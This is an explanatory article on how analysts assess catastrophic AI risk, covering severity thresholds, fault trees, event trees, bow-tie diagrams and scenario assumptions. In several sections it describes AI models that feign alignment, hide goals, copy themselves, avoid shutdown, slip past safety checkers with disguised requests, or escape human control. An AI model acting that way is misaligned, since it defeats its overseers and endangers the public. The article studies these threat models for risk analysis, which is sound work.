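# How catastrophe scenarios for advanced AI are assessed in mainstream risk analysis

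## What counts as an AI catastrophe, and how is its risk expressed?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) causes, or helps people to cause, harm on a very large scale: mass deaths, the breakdown of services on which millions depend, or a lasting loss of human control over events. The concern centres on general-purpose systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots and software agents. Governments, research institutes, AI companies, insurers and forecasters all try to estimate the likelihood and severity of such harm, and their answers differ widely. This is partly because they disagree about AI, and partly because "catastrophe" has no agreed meaning and a probability can refer to next year or to the whole century.

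The methods come largely from older industries. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which broke a catastrophic reactor failure into smaller events and gave each a probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the landmark study in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). PRA suits machines for which engineers can list the possible failures in advance. Nobody has such a list for a general-purpose AI system, so analysts have had to adapt the method.

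### Hazard, scenario and risk

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a dam above a town, a virus in a freezer, or a program that can break into other computers. A scenario is a stated causal path from the hazard to the harm, specific enough to assess. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity, over a stated period. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk in much the same way, as does ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many product-safety standards. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also uses an older definition from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), who described risk as a triplet: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be.

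*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that writers on AI often blur these terms. A common mistake is to treat a capability as a risk. For example, a model might be able to find unknown flaws in power station software and write code to exploit them. That ability is a hazard, and a test can measure it, but the test score alone is not enough to calculate the risk. For harm to occur, someone must want to attack a power station, obtain the model, get round its safeguards and reach the control system. The operator's defences must also fail, and the outage must last long enough to hurt people. The operator's engineers can also use the same model to find and fix the flaws.

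A statement of risk might look like this, with illustrative figures: there is a 1 in 200 chance that, within the next year, a criminal group uses the model to cut off a region's power for a week, at a cost of more than $1 billion. Touzet and colleagues complain that most published attempts to estimate AI risk stop at the capability score, which is an input to a risk model, not its output.

Risk analysts usually report probability and severity separately, because multiplying them hides important differences. A 1% chance of losing $1 billion and a 0.001% chance of losing $1 trillion both have an expected loss of $10 million, yet a government would prepare for them in very different ways. The UK's National Risk Register therefore plots each threat on a grid of likelihood against impact.

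### The ladder of severity

California sets one of the lowest thresholds for catastrophe. In September 2025 the state enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which requires large developers to assess and report catastrophic risks from "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a risk is catastrophic if a frontier model could foreseeably and materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people (often shortened to "50 deaths", which omits the injured) or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

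The incident must also involve conduct of one of these kinds:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evasion of control by the developer or user.

A thousand separate accidents with one death each would not meet the definition. An earlier draft set a different threshold, more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis.

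Researchers tend to set a higher threshold, each for their own purposes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition from the literature on the safety arguments that developers write for their models. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks and needed a top level for a five-point scale. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) set their thresholds to classify dangers. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest whose results are reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, wanted questions with countable answers.

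| Threshold | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | California's SB 53 |
| Thousands of deaths, or billions of dollars in damage | Definition quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* |
| More than 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | Saeri and colleagues |
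| Several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order | *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* |
| About 10% of the world's population affected, with eventual recovery possible | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | The tournament's "catastrophe" |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left alive | The tournament's "extinction" |

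Ten per cent of humanity is now more than 800 million people, about 16 million times the figure in California's SB 53. The term "global catastrophe" is usually used loosely to mean an event that seriously damages human well-being worldwide, and most incidents that met the SB 53 test would fall far short of that.

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The concept comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *Extinction of the human species* explains that it includes irrecoverable collapse and some lasting dystopias as well as premature extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects a simpler definition that counts only extinction, partly on the grounds that humanity will inevitably end at some point. Bostrom's definition addresses this problem by specifying that the extinction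 must be "premature".

Permanent disempowerment is hard to place in the table. In this scenario, AI systems take over every important decision for good, and people live on in comfort without any say. The tournament's judges would record no catastrophe because nobody has died, but under Bostrom's definition this could well be one. The most severe categories therefore use two different measures, deaths and lost prospects.

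Two people with the same beliefs about AI can give different estimates of its risk. Someone who thinks extinction is 2% likely and permanent disempowerment 18% likely could answer "2%" or "20%", depending on whether they take the question to include disempowerment. P(doom), an informal term for a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, is very ambiguous because people often quote it without defining doom or specifying a date.

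Survey estimates also need to be read with their definitions of catastrophe in mind. In the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction from AI. The panel that Saeri and colleagues consulted gave an average probability of 21.5% for catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities in the five years to late 2030, assuming nobody adds new safeguards. Losses of $100 billion were enough to meet that panel's definition, so its higher estimate does not show that it was more pessimistic than the tournament's experts. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the top level of their severity scale may not be equally severe for every kind of harm. "Authoritarian lock-in", for example, may be comparable to 100 million deaths rather than one million.

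### Three families of scenario

The first family is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for instance by building a biological weapon or attacking a bank's computers. People tried to cause such harm before AI existed, so analysts try to isolate the uplift, which is how much AI increases an attacker's chance of success or the number of attackers.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways that people cannot readily stop or reverse. Bengio and colleagues point out that a system needs both the capability to cause this and a propensity to use it against human intentions. They add that the risk also depends heavily on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. For example, an agent deployed with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service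 chatbot lacks.

The term covers events of very different size. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) divides them into "deviation", which causes some harm but less than a national emergency; "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost; and "strict" loss of control, which ends in human extinction. The scheme has no obvious category for outcomes in which people are disempowered but survive.

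In the remaining family, failures spread through systems that depend on AI. This can happen without an attacker or an AI with aims of its own. If hospitals, payment networks and grid operators all rely on the same model, one fault can reach all of them at once, and each failure can bring down other dependent services. Apollo Research calls a fault without misaligned aims a "pure malfunction", and recommends that deployers look for cascades across connected AI and non-AI systems before using a system in a high-stakes setting. Such an accident seems to fall outside SB 53 however many people it kills, because an ordinary fault is not weapons assistance, a crime committed by an unsupervised AI, or an escape from control.

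Other schemes group the risks differently. Bengio and colleagues use the headings malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They place loss of control under malfunctions, and their chapter on systemic risks covers jobs and human autonomy. In the EU's AI Act, "systemic risk" instead means large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The categories also overlap in practice. If a person instructs an AI system to escape human control and it succeeds, misuse has led to loss of control.

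### Why a probability needs a period

Saeri and colleagues use 10% over five years as a reference level for comparing their 24 risks. A 10% risk by 2100 is far smaller per year. Spread evenly over 75 years, it comes to about 0.14% a year, compared with 2.1% a year for 10% in five years. If that higher rate continued for 75 years, the total risk would reach 79%.

The conversion works as follows. Let p be the chance that the event happens in a given year, if it has not happened already. The chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance that the event happens at some point in those n years is what remains:

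1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 0.2% and n at 25, this gives 1 − 0.998^25, or about 4.9%. Adding the annual risks gives 5%, which is close enough when the risk is small. At 5% a year, addition gives an impossible 125% over 25 years, while the formula gives 72%.

Rearranging the same formula gives the yearly rate as 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n), where R is the total risk over n years. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* applies this to the tournament's forecasts, which cover the 78 years from the start of 2023 to the end of 2100. A 3% risk over that span is about 0.039% a year, or roughly 1 in 2,600.

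A constant yearly rate is a strong assumption for AI because it implies that the danger next year equals the danger in twenty years, as if models did not become more capable, safeguards did not improve and people did not change how they use either. An analyst who expects change has to give each year its own rate and multiply together the yearly chances of avoiding catastrophe. The same total can then hide very different timing. A risk of 1% a year for five years and nothing afterwards adds up to 4.9%, as does a steady 0.2% a year over 25 years. About four-fifths of the steady risk falls after the fifth year, but all of the 1% risk falls within the first five, so a precaution that takes six years to build would do nothing to reduce it.

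Probabilities also express two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation that remains even when the process is fully known, as with a fair die. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and can shrink as evidence arrives. Touzet and colleagues regard the uncertainty about AI as largely epistemic, so a figure such as 5% is usually someone's degree of belief rather than an observed frequency.

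### Who makes assessments, and in what order

Governments assess AI alongside floods, pandemics and other emergencies. Research institutes model particular scenarios, AI developers test their own systems before release, insurers must decide which losses to cover and at what price, and forecasters put probabilities on precisely worded questions. Official demands for such work have grown faster than agreement on how to do it. The EU's AI Act, SB 53 and the commitments developers made at a summit in Seoul in 2024 all call for risk assessments but, as Jackson and colleagues observe, largely leave the methods open. The EU's code of practice calls for the "state of the art" without defining it.

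Analysts disagree less about the order of work. They first define the harm, its threshold and the period. In the power-station example, this is an AI-assisted attack that costs more than $1 billion within a year. Next, they trace each step from the model's ability to the blackout and mark where a defence could stop the attack. Then they estimate how likely each step is and how much damage would follow. Touzet and colleagues insist on combining tracing and estimating, because analysts need scenarios to avoid leaving out paths and estimates to weigh trade-offs.

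The analysts then compare the risk with other risks or with a risk threshold, a level above which an activity is unacceptable or needs further safeguards. Finally, someone acts on the result. For example, the developer might restrict access to the model, or the grid operator might repair its software. This last step belongs to risk management, the wider, continuous process that includes risk assessment. Each action or new model changes the path that the analysts traced, so they then have to revise their estimates.

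## How do analysts trace the path from an AI system to a catastrophe?

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 made the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees, two kinds of diagram that risk analysts now apply to AI. A fault tree works backwards from a harm, such as damage to a reactor's core, to the combinations of equipment failures, human errors and outside events that could produce it. An event tree works forwards from an initial event, such as a loss of coolant, through the possible successes and failures of the safety systems and operators that respond to it.

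As Jackson and colleagues point out, both methods in their classical form depend on a list of possible failures, and no such list exists for general-purpose AI. Reactor engineers can write one because they know which pumps, valves and power supplies a plant contains and what each is for. Analysts still draw the trees for AI, and an example shows what they gain and what they miss.

### A power outage, traced backwards

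Suppose a criminal group uses an AI model to help it cut off a region's electricity for more than a week. The analyst first picks an event in the middle of the scenario, such as intruders gaining control of the equipment that switches the region's power on and off. The analyst then traces back to the event's causes and forward to its consequences. The fault tree covers everything before the event. The probabilities are illustrative and refer to a single year.

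- Intruders gain control of the switching equipment (AND: all three of the following must happen)
  - A capable group decides to attack: 0.5
  - The group obtains useful help from AI (OR: either route is enough)
    - It gets round the safeguards on a commercial model: 0.1
    - It obtains a model that has no safeguards: 0.2
  - The operator's defences fail (AND: both barriers must fail)
    - The outer defences fail: 0.1
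    - The inner barrier around the switching equipment fails: 0.2

An AND gate joins events that must all happen. If the events are independent, meaning that one does not change the chance of another, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. The operator's defences fail only if both barriers fail, so the chance that they fail is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

An OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough to cause the next step. The analyst calculates the probability that none of them happens and subtracts it from 1. The probability that both routes to AI help fail is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the probability that the group gets help is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 would give 0.30, which is too high because it counts twice the cases in which both routes work.

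The AND gate at the top then gives 0.5 × 0.28 × 0.02 = 0.0028, or about 1 in 360. Simple multiplication gives the wrong answer when the steps aren't independent, and real steps seldom are, because a model that is good at one part of an attack is probably good at others.

A minimal cut set is a combination of basic failures that is just enough to cause the top event. This tree has two, which differ only in where the group gets its model. If the commercial developer made its safeguards perfect, the group could still use the other model, and the total would fall only from 0.0028 to 0.0020. If the grid operator halved the failure rate of either barrier, the total would fall to 0.0014, because both sets require both barriers to fail. Touzet and colleagues suggest using minimal cut sets to decide which paths to quantify and fix first.

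### The same outage, traced forwards

The event tree starts with the intruders in control but no outage yet, and it branches at each point where the operator might still stop or limit the harm. For example, the operator might have a 0.5 chance of detecting the intruders before they switch anything off. If detection fails, there might be a 0.6 chance of containing the outage to a small area, and if that fails too, a 0.75 chance of restoring the region's power within a week.

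| What happens after the intrusion | Calculation | Chance, given an intrusion | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator detects the intruders in time, no outage | 0.5 | 50% | 0.14% |
| Outage, contained to a small area | 0.5 × 0.6 | 30% | 0.084% |
| Regional outage, power back within a week | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.75 | 15% | 0.042% |
| Regional outage of more than a week | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 | 5% | 0.014% |

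The last column multiplies each result by the 0.0028 from the fault tree. The long outage comes to about 1 in 7,100 a year.

Each branch can have its own fault tree. Detection might fail because the monitoring software misses the intruders or because staff dismiss its warning, and an OR gate would combine these two causes. Touzet and colleagues describe combining the two kinds of tree as typical practice in complex systems, with the event tree setting out the sequence and fault trees giving the failure probabilities of the safety systems along it.

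Analysts can also use the event tree to assess measures that have nothing to do with AI. If a stock of spare equipment cut the chance of a slow restoration from 25% to 10%, the risk of a long regional outage would fall by 60%, whatever AI model the attackers had used.

### Bow-ties and control loops

Analysts draw a bow-tie diagram by placing the fault tree to the left of the central event and the event tree to its right. They use it to mark preventive barriers between the causes and the event, and mitigating barriers between the event and its consequences. Touzet and colleagues sketch one for the event "human loses effective control over a powerful AI agent". Their causes include unexpected new capabilities and an AI that only pretends to share its developers' aims. As preventive barriers, they list adversarial testing, limits on computing power and tools for inspecting a model's internal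 workings. As mitigating barriers, they list internationally coordinated shutdown procedures and plans for responding to incidents.

A bow-tie diagram suits AI better than a single tree when several organisations have to divide the work. In the outage example, the model's developer is responsible for one barrier, the grid operator for several, and emergency planners for the last ones. The diagram is useful for this even if nobody can estimate the probability of any of the causes. But it needs a central event that people can recognise, and they might not know when a loss of control had happened.

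System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe control actions rather than broken parts. The analyst draws the system as a set of control loops, in which a controller gives orders and receives feedback. A controller can act unsafely by giving an order at the wrong moment, giving it too late or failing to give it. Suppose the shift supervisor at the grid company can isolate the switching equipment from the outside world, but waits twenty minutes because the screens show normal readings. No component has failed, so a fault tree built from component failures might well miss the delay.

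Touzet and colleagues' paper uses the release of a language model as its example. An automated checker compares the model's answers with company policy, and a human team monitors the model after release. The unsafe control action is that the checker approves a dangerous biological request in disguised wording and the human override comes too late. The analyst has to ask what information each controller had and how quickly it could act, which matters a great deal when software makes decisions faster than people can review them. But STPA is mainly qualitative and does not by itself give a probability.

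Ze Shen Chin, in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, suggests using traditional techniques for linear risks, in which one step leads to the next, and STPA for non-linear ones, with feedback loops and cascading failures. Chin bases this rule on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that small failures in complex, tightly connected systems can combine into a disaster that nobody foresaw. The rule can be hard to apply because the same risk can have both linear and non-linear stages. Chin classes AI-assisted cyberattacks as linear, but an attack on a power grid can begin as a linear sequence and become a cascade once the first power lines fail.

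### The PRA for AI framework

Trees and control loops help once an analyst has a scenario in mind, but they offer little help in deciding which scenarios to consider. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a non-profit project, try to fill this gap in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). Their procedure, "PRA for AI", is built into a spreadsheet workbook. They chose breadth over depth, on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

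The assessors begin by choosing how thorough to be, from a quick scan of broad topics to a detailed study of how harms interact and spread. They then work through a list of the system's aspects, which fall into four categories:

- capabilities, such as planning or reasoning;
- domain knowledge, such as expertise in cybersecurity or biology;
- affordances, meaning the inputs, settings and surroundings that let the system act, such as internet access;
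- impact domains, the parts of life where harm would occur, such as infrastructure or public health.

The assessors imagine raising each aspect in turn to the highest level plausible for this system, with everything else fixed, and ask what new harms would become possible. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis. The assessors also consider both harm from incompetence, where the system fails at something people want, and harm from competence, where it succeeds at something they do not want. Accuracy tests catch many failures from incompetence, but Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms.

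In a more thorough assessment, the team also looks at how a system's capabilities and access combine. Strong logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer network might each be tolerable alone, but together they could allow a system to plan a sophisticated attack.

The next stage is to trace pathways from source to harm. In the framework's terms, the source in the outage example is the model's knowledge of cybersecurity. The first hazard, close to the source, is the bypassing of security controls. An intermediate step is that someone sends unauthorised commands to industrial equipment. The next hazard, close to the harm, is the infiltration of the grid's controls. The pathway ends in the impact domain of infrastructure and institutions. Assessors use event trees to help trace it forwards from the source and fault trees to help trace it backwards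 from the harm, because each direction can reveal steps that the other misses.

CARMA's project page, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, lists some events that might start a path from an AI system to a catastrophe. A hostile user might defeat the model's safeguards, further training might change its behaviour, the model might get an important fact wrong, or its capabilities might suddenly jump.

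Assessors use a prepared list of mechanisms to note how a harm spreads or changes from one step to the next. In one of Wisakanto and colleagues' examples, a diagnostic system is biased against a group of patients. The small harms accumulate with use, other hospitals adopt similar models that make the same mistakes, and medical practice adapts until doctors rely on the systems. The result is a public health problem that involves no attacker.

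The assessors then estimate severity and likelihood in bands. The six severity bands range from marginal harm to global catastrophe, with separate descriptions for deaths, economic damage, environmental damage and other kinds of loss. The nine likelihood bands range from better than 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion over the chosen period. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer bands because an exact figure for an unprecedented event would imply false precision. The assessors estimate each step in the pathway before judging the whole, and they record their evidence and assumptions. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that is partial evidence about one step, and the assessors have to judge how closely the test resembled real conditions.

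Finally, a table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9, and the workbook produces a report card. The card shows the highest level that any scenario reached for each group of aspects. A separate chart can sort the scenarios under six headings, such as critical infrastructure failure and governance breakdown. When team members disagree widely, they compare their reasoning, and if a gap remains, they put the higher estimate on the card.

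Taking the maximum keeps a severe risk from disappearing into an average, but ten scenarios at level 6 then look the same on the card as one, although together they are more dangerous. Adding scenarios can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a thorough team may give a system a worse card than a hasty team would. Readers can partly allow for both problems because the workbook also records the number of scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, and the depth of the assessment.

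Jackson and colleagues call the framework "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is one of their co-authors, so their judgment is not independent. CARMA released the workbook as an early test version in November 2024. Its designers invited comments from experts in high-risk industries, who liked the tracing in both directions and asked for exercises to calibrate assessors before they start. This feedback does not show whether two teams would give the same system similar cards. Wisakanto and colleagues leave that question to future studies and accept that the results "may not be perfectly reproducible".

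### Starting from the catastrophe instead

Wisakanto and colleagues start with one AI system and ask what it could lead to. Chin starts with six kinds of catastrophe and draws one pathway for each, from a hazard through an event to its consequences.

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | A model with relevant capabilities | Someone releases a harmful agent | Mass injury and death |
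| Cyber offence | A model that can attack computers | A cyberattack | Damaged infrastructure, disrupted supplies, conflict |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | The AI creates bioweapons and builds drones | Human extinction |
| Gradual loss of control | AI with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | People lose their autonomy |
| Environmental risk | Energy-intensive data centres | Growing use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm |
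| Geopolitical risk | Unstable relations between states | Almost any trigger | International conflict and war |

Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions: whether anyone intends the harm, whether it comes from competence or failure, whether humans or AIs cause it, whether one agent or many are involved, whether its course is linear, whether it falls on outsiders, and whether it is direct or indirect. The dimensions help analysts find general remedies. For instance, checking customers' identities helps against deliberate misuse but does little about accidents. The pathways help them find remedies for a particular scenario, such as better cyber defences.

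This approach covers risks that an assessor who examines one model at a time could easily overlook. In the environmental case, the hazard is the data center itself, regardless of what its models can do. In the case of gradual loss of control, the hazard is a capability that people want, so there is little room to reduce the risk at its source, and most of the effort has to come later, in how society adopts AI. The geopolitical pathway is hard to represent as an event tree because it has no particular first event to branch from.

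Chin acknowledges that each pathway is only one example and has no probability attached. The one for sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction. According to Chin, people who argue for this risk seldom spell out the physical steps, because they regard disaster as the default result once a superintelligent AI exists. If an analyst drew that argument as a tree, nearly all the disagreement would be about one branch, the step from "a superintelligent AI exists" to "people cannot stop it". Sceptics would want that branch divided into smaller steps. Those who accept the argument can reply that an AI more capable than humans would find steps nobody had drawn.

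### Failures that nobody listed

The same difficulty affects less exotic scenarios, because a route missing from a fault tree is treated as having zero probability. Suppose a supplier has connected its own AI agent to the region's switching equipment for maintenance, giving attackers a way past both barriers. If that route has a 1% chance of success in a year, the true probability of an intrusion is 1 − 0.9972 × 0.99, or about 1.3%. This is more than four times the 0.28% calculated from the tree, and checking the listed branches more carefully would not reveal the mistake.

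Wisakanto and colleagues give reasons to expect more such gaps with AI than with older machines. An engineer can divide a power network into generators, lines and breakers and combine their known failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network similarly. Developers also keep changing their systems through further training and new releases, and a system may reach its goal in a way its designers never considered. The researchers compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

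Working through a list of aspects widens the search for risks, but analysts can still miss some. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that their method does not fully address unknown risks, and they warn that ready-made categories and examples can limit what assessors imagine.

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and concluded that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk. A lower bound can help compare two countermeasures, but showing that a system is safe requires an upper bound. The workshop produced no objective test for when a list of scenarios is long enough. Omissions can also make a risk look too large. If an analyst forgets that engineers can operate some of a power grid by hand, an outage will seem more likely than it is.

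Much of the missing information lies outside the AI model. Of the five basic events in the outage tree, the commercial developer controls only the strength of its own safeguards. The rest depend on criminals, other developers and the grid operator, which may have good reasons not to publish its weaknesses. A tree also shows a single moment, while attackers change tactics and defenders repair their systems, sometimes within a single attack. Analysts can redraw the tree often or simulate how the two sides respond to each other, but participants in the workshop doubted that the field had the resources to keep up.

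Analysts also struggle to check one team's work against another's. Fault trees, event trees and networks of conditional probabilities each combine evidence differently, and analysts do not agree on which suits which AI risk. In cybersecurity, they can name the steps of a scenario using MITRE ATT&CK, a shared catalogue of attackers' techniques. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for biological weapons or loss of control, so two teams may divide the same scenario at different points and get results that are hard to compare. They still see some advantage in having several models. If differently built diagrams rank the same countermeasures in the same order, a government can use that ranking even when the probabilities disagree.

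They also argue that drawing the diagram is useful even before anyone adds numbers, because it reveals assumptions, gaps in the evidence and the steps on which an attack depends. The outage tree, for example, shows even without probabilities that both kinds of AI model lead to the same two barriers, and that the grid operator can strengthen these without knowing which model an attacker will use. To choose between a stronger barrier and a stock of spare equipment, the operator would also need at least rough probabilities.

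## What do assessments assume about how a catastrophe would unfold?

The outage tree includes several assumptions besides its probabilities. It begins with a criminal group that chooses to attack, so a person is always the cause. It treats the outage as one event with a clear start. It holds the strength of the attackers' AI and of the operator's defences constant all year, and it leaves out the possibility that an earlier, smaller attack puts the operator on guard. Another analyst could reasonably change any of these assumptions and get a very different answer from the same evidence.

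### A tool for attackers, or the attacker itself

Many assessors assume AI would worsen known dangers, such as pandemics and cyberattacks. The research institute RAND largely does so in its assessment of six global hazards. Known dangers have a record, so analysts can start from historical rates. If a serious cyberattack on a power grid has a 1% chance of happening in a year, and an analyst thinks AI raises that chance by half, AI adds half a percentage point. Without strong evidence that AI greatly increases the danger, the estimate stays close to the historical rate, so this assumption tends to keep it low.

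Other assessments, including a later set of extinction scenarios from RAND, consider what AI itself could do as the actor. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) finds that arguments of this kind often depend on two claims that Bostrom developed. The orthogonality thesis is that an AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources, because these help achieve nearly any goal. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, a superintelligent AI with the goal of making paperclips kills people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material.

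There is no historical rate for such an event, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how far the analyst accepts the argument. An analyst who accepts both claims, and thinks developers will build such an AI without controlling its goals, can reach a very high probability, while one who rejects either claim may put it at or near zero.

In a fault tree, the two views differ mainly at the start. An AI that attacked the grid would face the same barriers as a criminal group, but no person would have to decide to attack. That step has a probability of 0.5 in the outage tree, so removing it only doubles the result. The lack of willing attackers provides much more of the protection against harms that almost nobody wants, such as the release of a pandemic virus. The analyst then has to replace a question about human motives, for which there is some evidence, with one about how AI systems behave.

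### One decisive event, or many smaller ones

An existential catastrophe is usually pictured as one abrupt, large-scale event, a view Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this part of the definition, saying that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history".

Under her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, AI first causes many serious but survivable disruptions. Fake news footage damages trust, automated attacks make services less reliable, and workers lose their jobs. These problems then reinforce one another and weaken the systems that normally help a society recover. Eventually a modest shock, possibly unrelated to AI, sets off irreversible failures.

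Suppose a severe political or financial shock has a 2% chance of occurring each year, and 1 in 100 such shocks would end in collapse. The annual risk of collapse is then 0.02%. If years of disruption from AI raise the proportion to 1 in 5, the annual risk becomes 0.4%, twenty times higher, even though shocks are no more frequent and none of them involves AI. An assessor who counts only disasters that AI causes directly would record no increase.

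Kasirzadeh also uses the hypothesis to connect two groups of researchers who often don't address each other's concerns. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has said that his worries about extinction "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, who studies harms such as discrimination. If harms to society can add up to a collapse, both groups are studying parts of the same problem.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a catastrophe that could happen slowly, without a collapse. In its account, economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, customers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can do people's work better and more cheaply, competition pushes firms and states to replace them, and people lose much of their influence. Losing influence in one area makes losing it in another more likely. For example, companies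 that profit from automation can press for laws that favour it, while citizens who no longer earn much have less power to resist. The paper argues that this could happen without a hostile AI or any single transformative advance.

A catastrophe could leave people disempowered but comfortable, or much worse off. In the version Chin charts in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford what they need to survive.

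*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both accounts for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. Advanced AI depends on chip factories, power stations and willing investors, so a society whose institutions were failing might stop producing better AI before the damage became permanent. The objection is stronger against Kasirzadeh's account, in which society breaks down, than against Kulveit and colleagues' account, in which the economy could flourish without human workers.

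Sceptics can also argue that slow harm leaves time to correct it, since voters who lose their jobs can elect a government that taxes or restricts AI. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that each step looks beneficial to whoever takes it, and that people's power to object shrinks as the process continues. It is unclear whether voters would act early enough, and in the past they have sometimes done so and sometimes not.

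The risk from accumulating disruptions is also hard to measure. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis depends on critical thresholds beyond which a society cannot recover, but she leaves locating them to other research. Until someone does, an analyst can list possible disruptions but cannot say how many would prevent recovery. Accumulation therefore adds an amount to the risk estimate that nobody can yet calculate, and omitting it amounts to assuming that it adds nothing.

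### Steady progress, or a sharp acceleration

Assessments must also assume how capable AI will be during the period they cover. Experts' forecasts for when AI will reach human level range over decades, so some assessors avoid choosing a date. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures for officials to test their policies against.

| Scenario | AI's abilities by 2030 | Control and defence |
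|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows; AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | AI sometimes acts unexpectedly but does little damage; defence generally keeps pace with attack |
| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | Attack generally outpaces defence; operators occasionally lose control of AI systems |
| Augmented Growth | Progress continues; AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Earlier incidents have led to better safeguards and international standards |
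| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | AI generally acts as intended, but serious misuse persists and unemployment rises sharply |
| Take-Off | Progress accelerates; AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI systems with hidden goals have significant control over critical systems |

The scenarios come from six uncertainties, including capability, security and global cooperation, each scored from 1 to 5. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, but Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier only 2. Much of the difference arises because anyone in Open Frontier can download a highly capable model and remove its safeguards, and compute shortages and export controls do little to restrain its use. Slower progress therefore does not guarantee low risk. The Office adds that a slowdown could make institutions more likely to be "surprised" by a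 later breakthrough.

The Office gives no likelihoods for the five scenarios, so having five of them does not mean each has a 20% chance of coming true. For the original set in 2023, the Office combined two extremes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 possibilities. It removed those that made little sense, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative among the remaining 13. The 2026 set uses the same basic approach, with one more uncertainty and new narratives.

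All five scenarios leave out any new action by the UK government, so they show what such action might have to prevent. Take-Off is the only scenario with a sharp acceleration, but in it a race between the US and China also takes priority over safety. A reader therefore cannot tell from the five scenarios how much of Take-Off's danger comes from speed and how much from the race.

AI 2027, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes how AI progress might accelerate. In the scenario, a leading US company uses AI to write its software and then to do its AI research. Each generation of models helps build the next, so work that would have taken years takes months. The company's staff lose the ability to check whether the models share their aims. In one ending, the race with China continues and AI kills almost everyone. In the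 other, the company slows down and regains control of its models.

When the authors later graded their predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, while most of their qualitative predictions held up. In the scenario, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take about 35 months, until spring 2028. The grading covers only the early part of the scenario, before AI greatly speeds up its own development, so it gives little evidence about whether that acceleration will happen.

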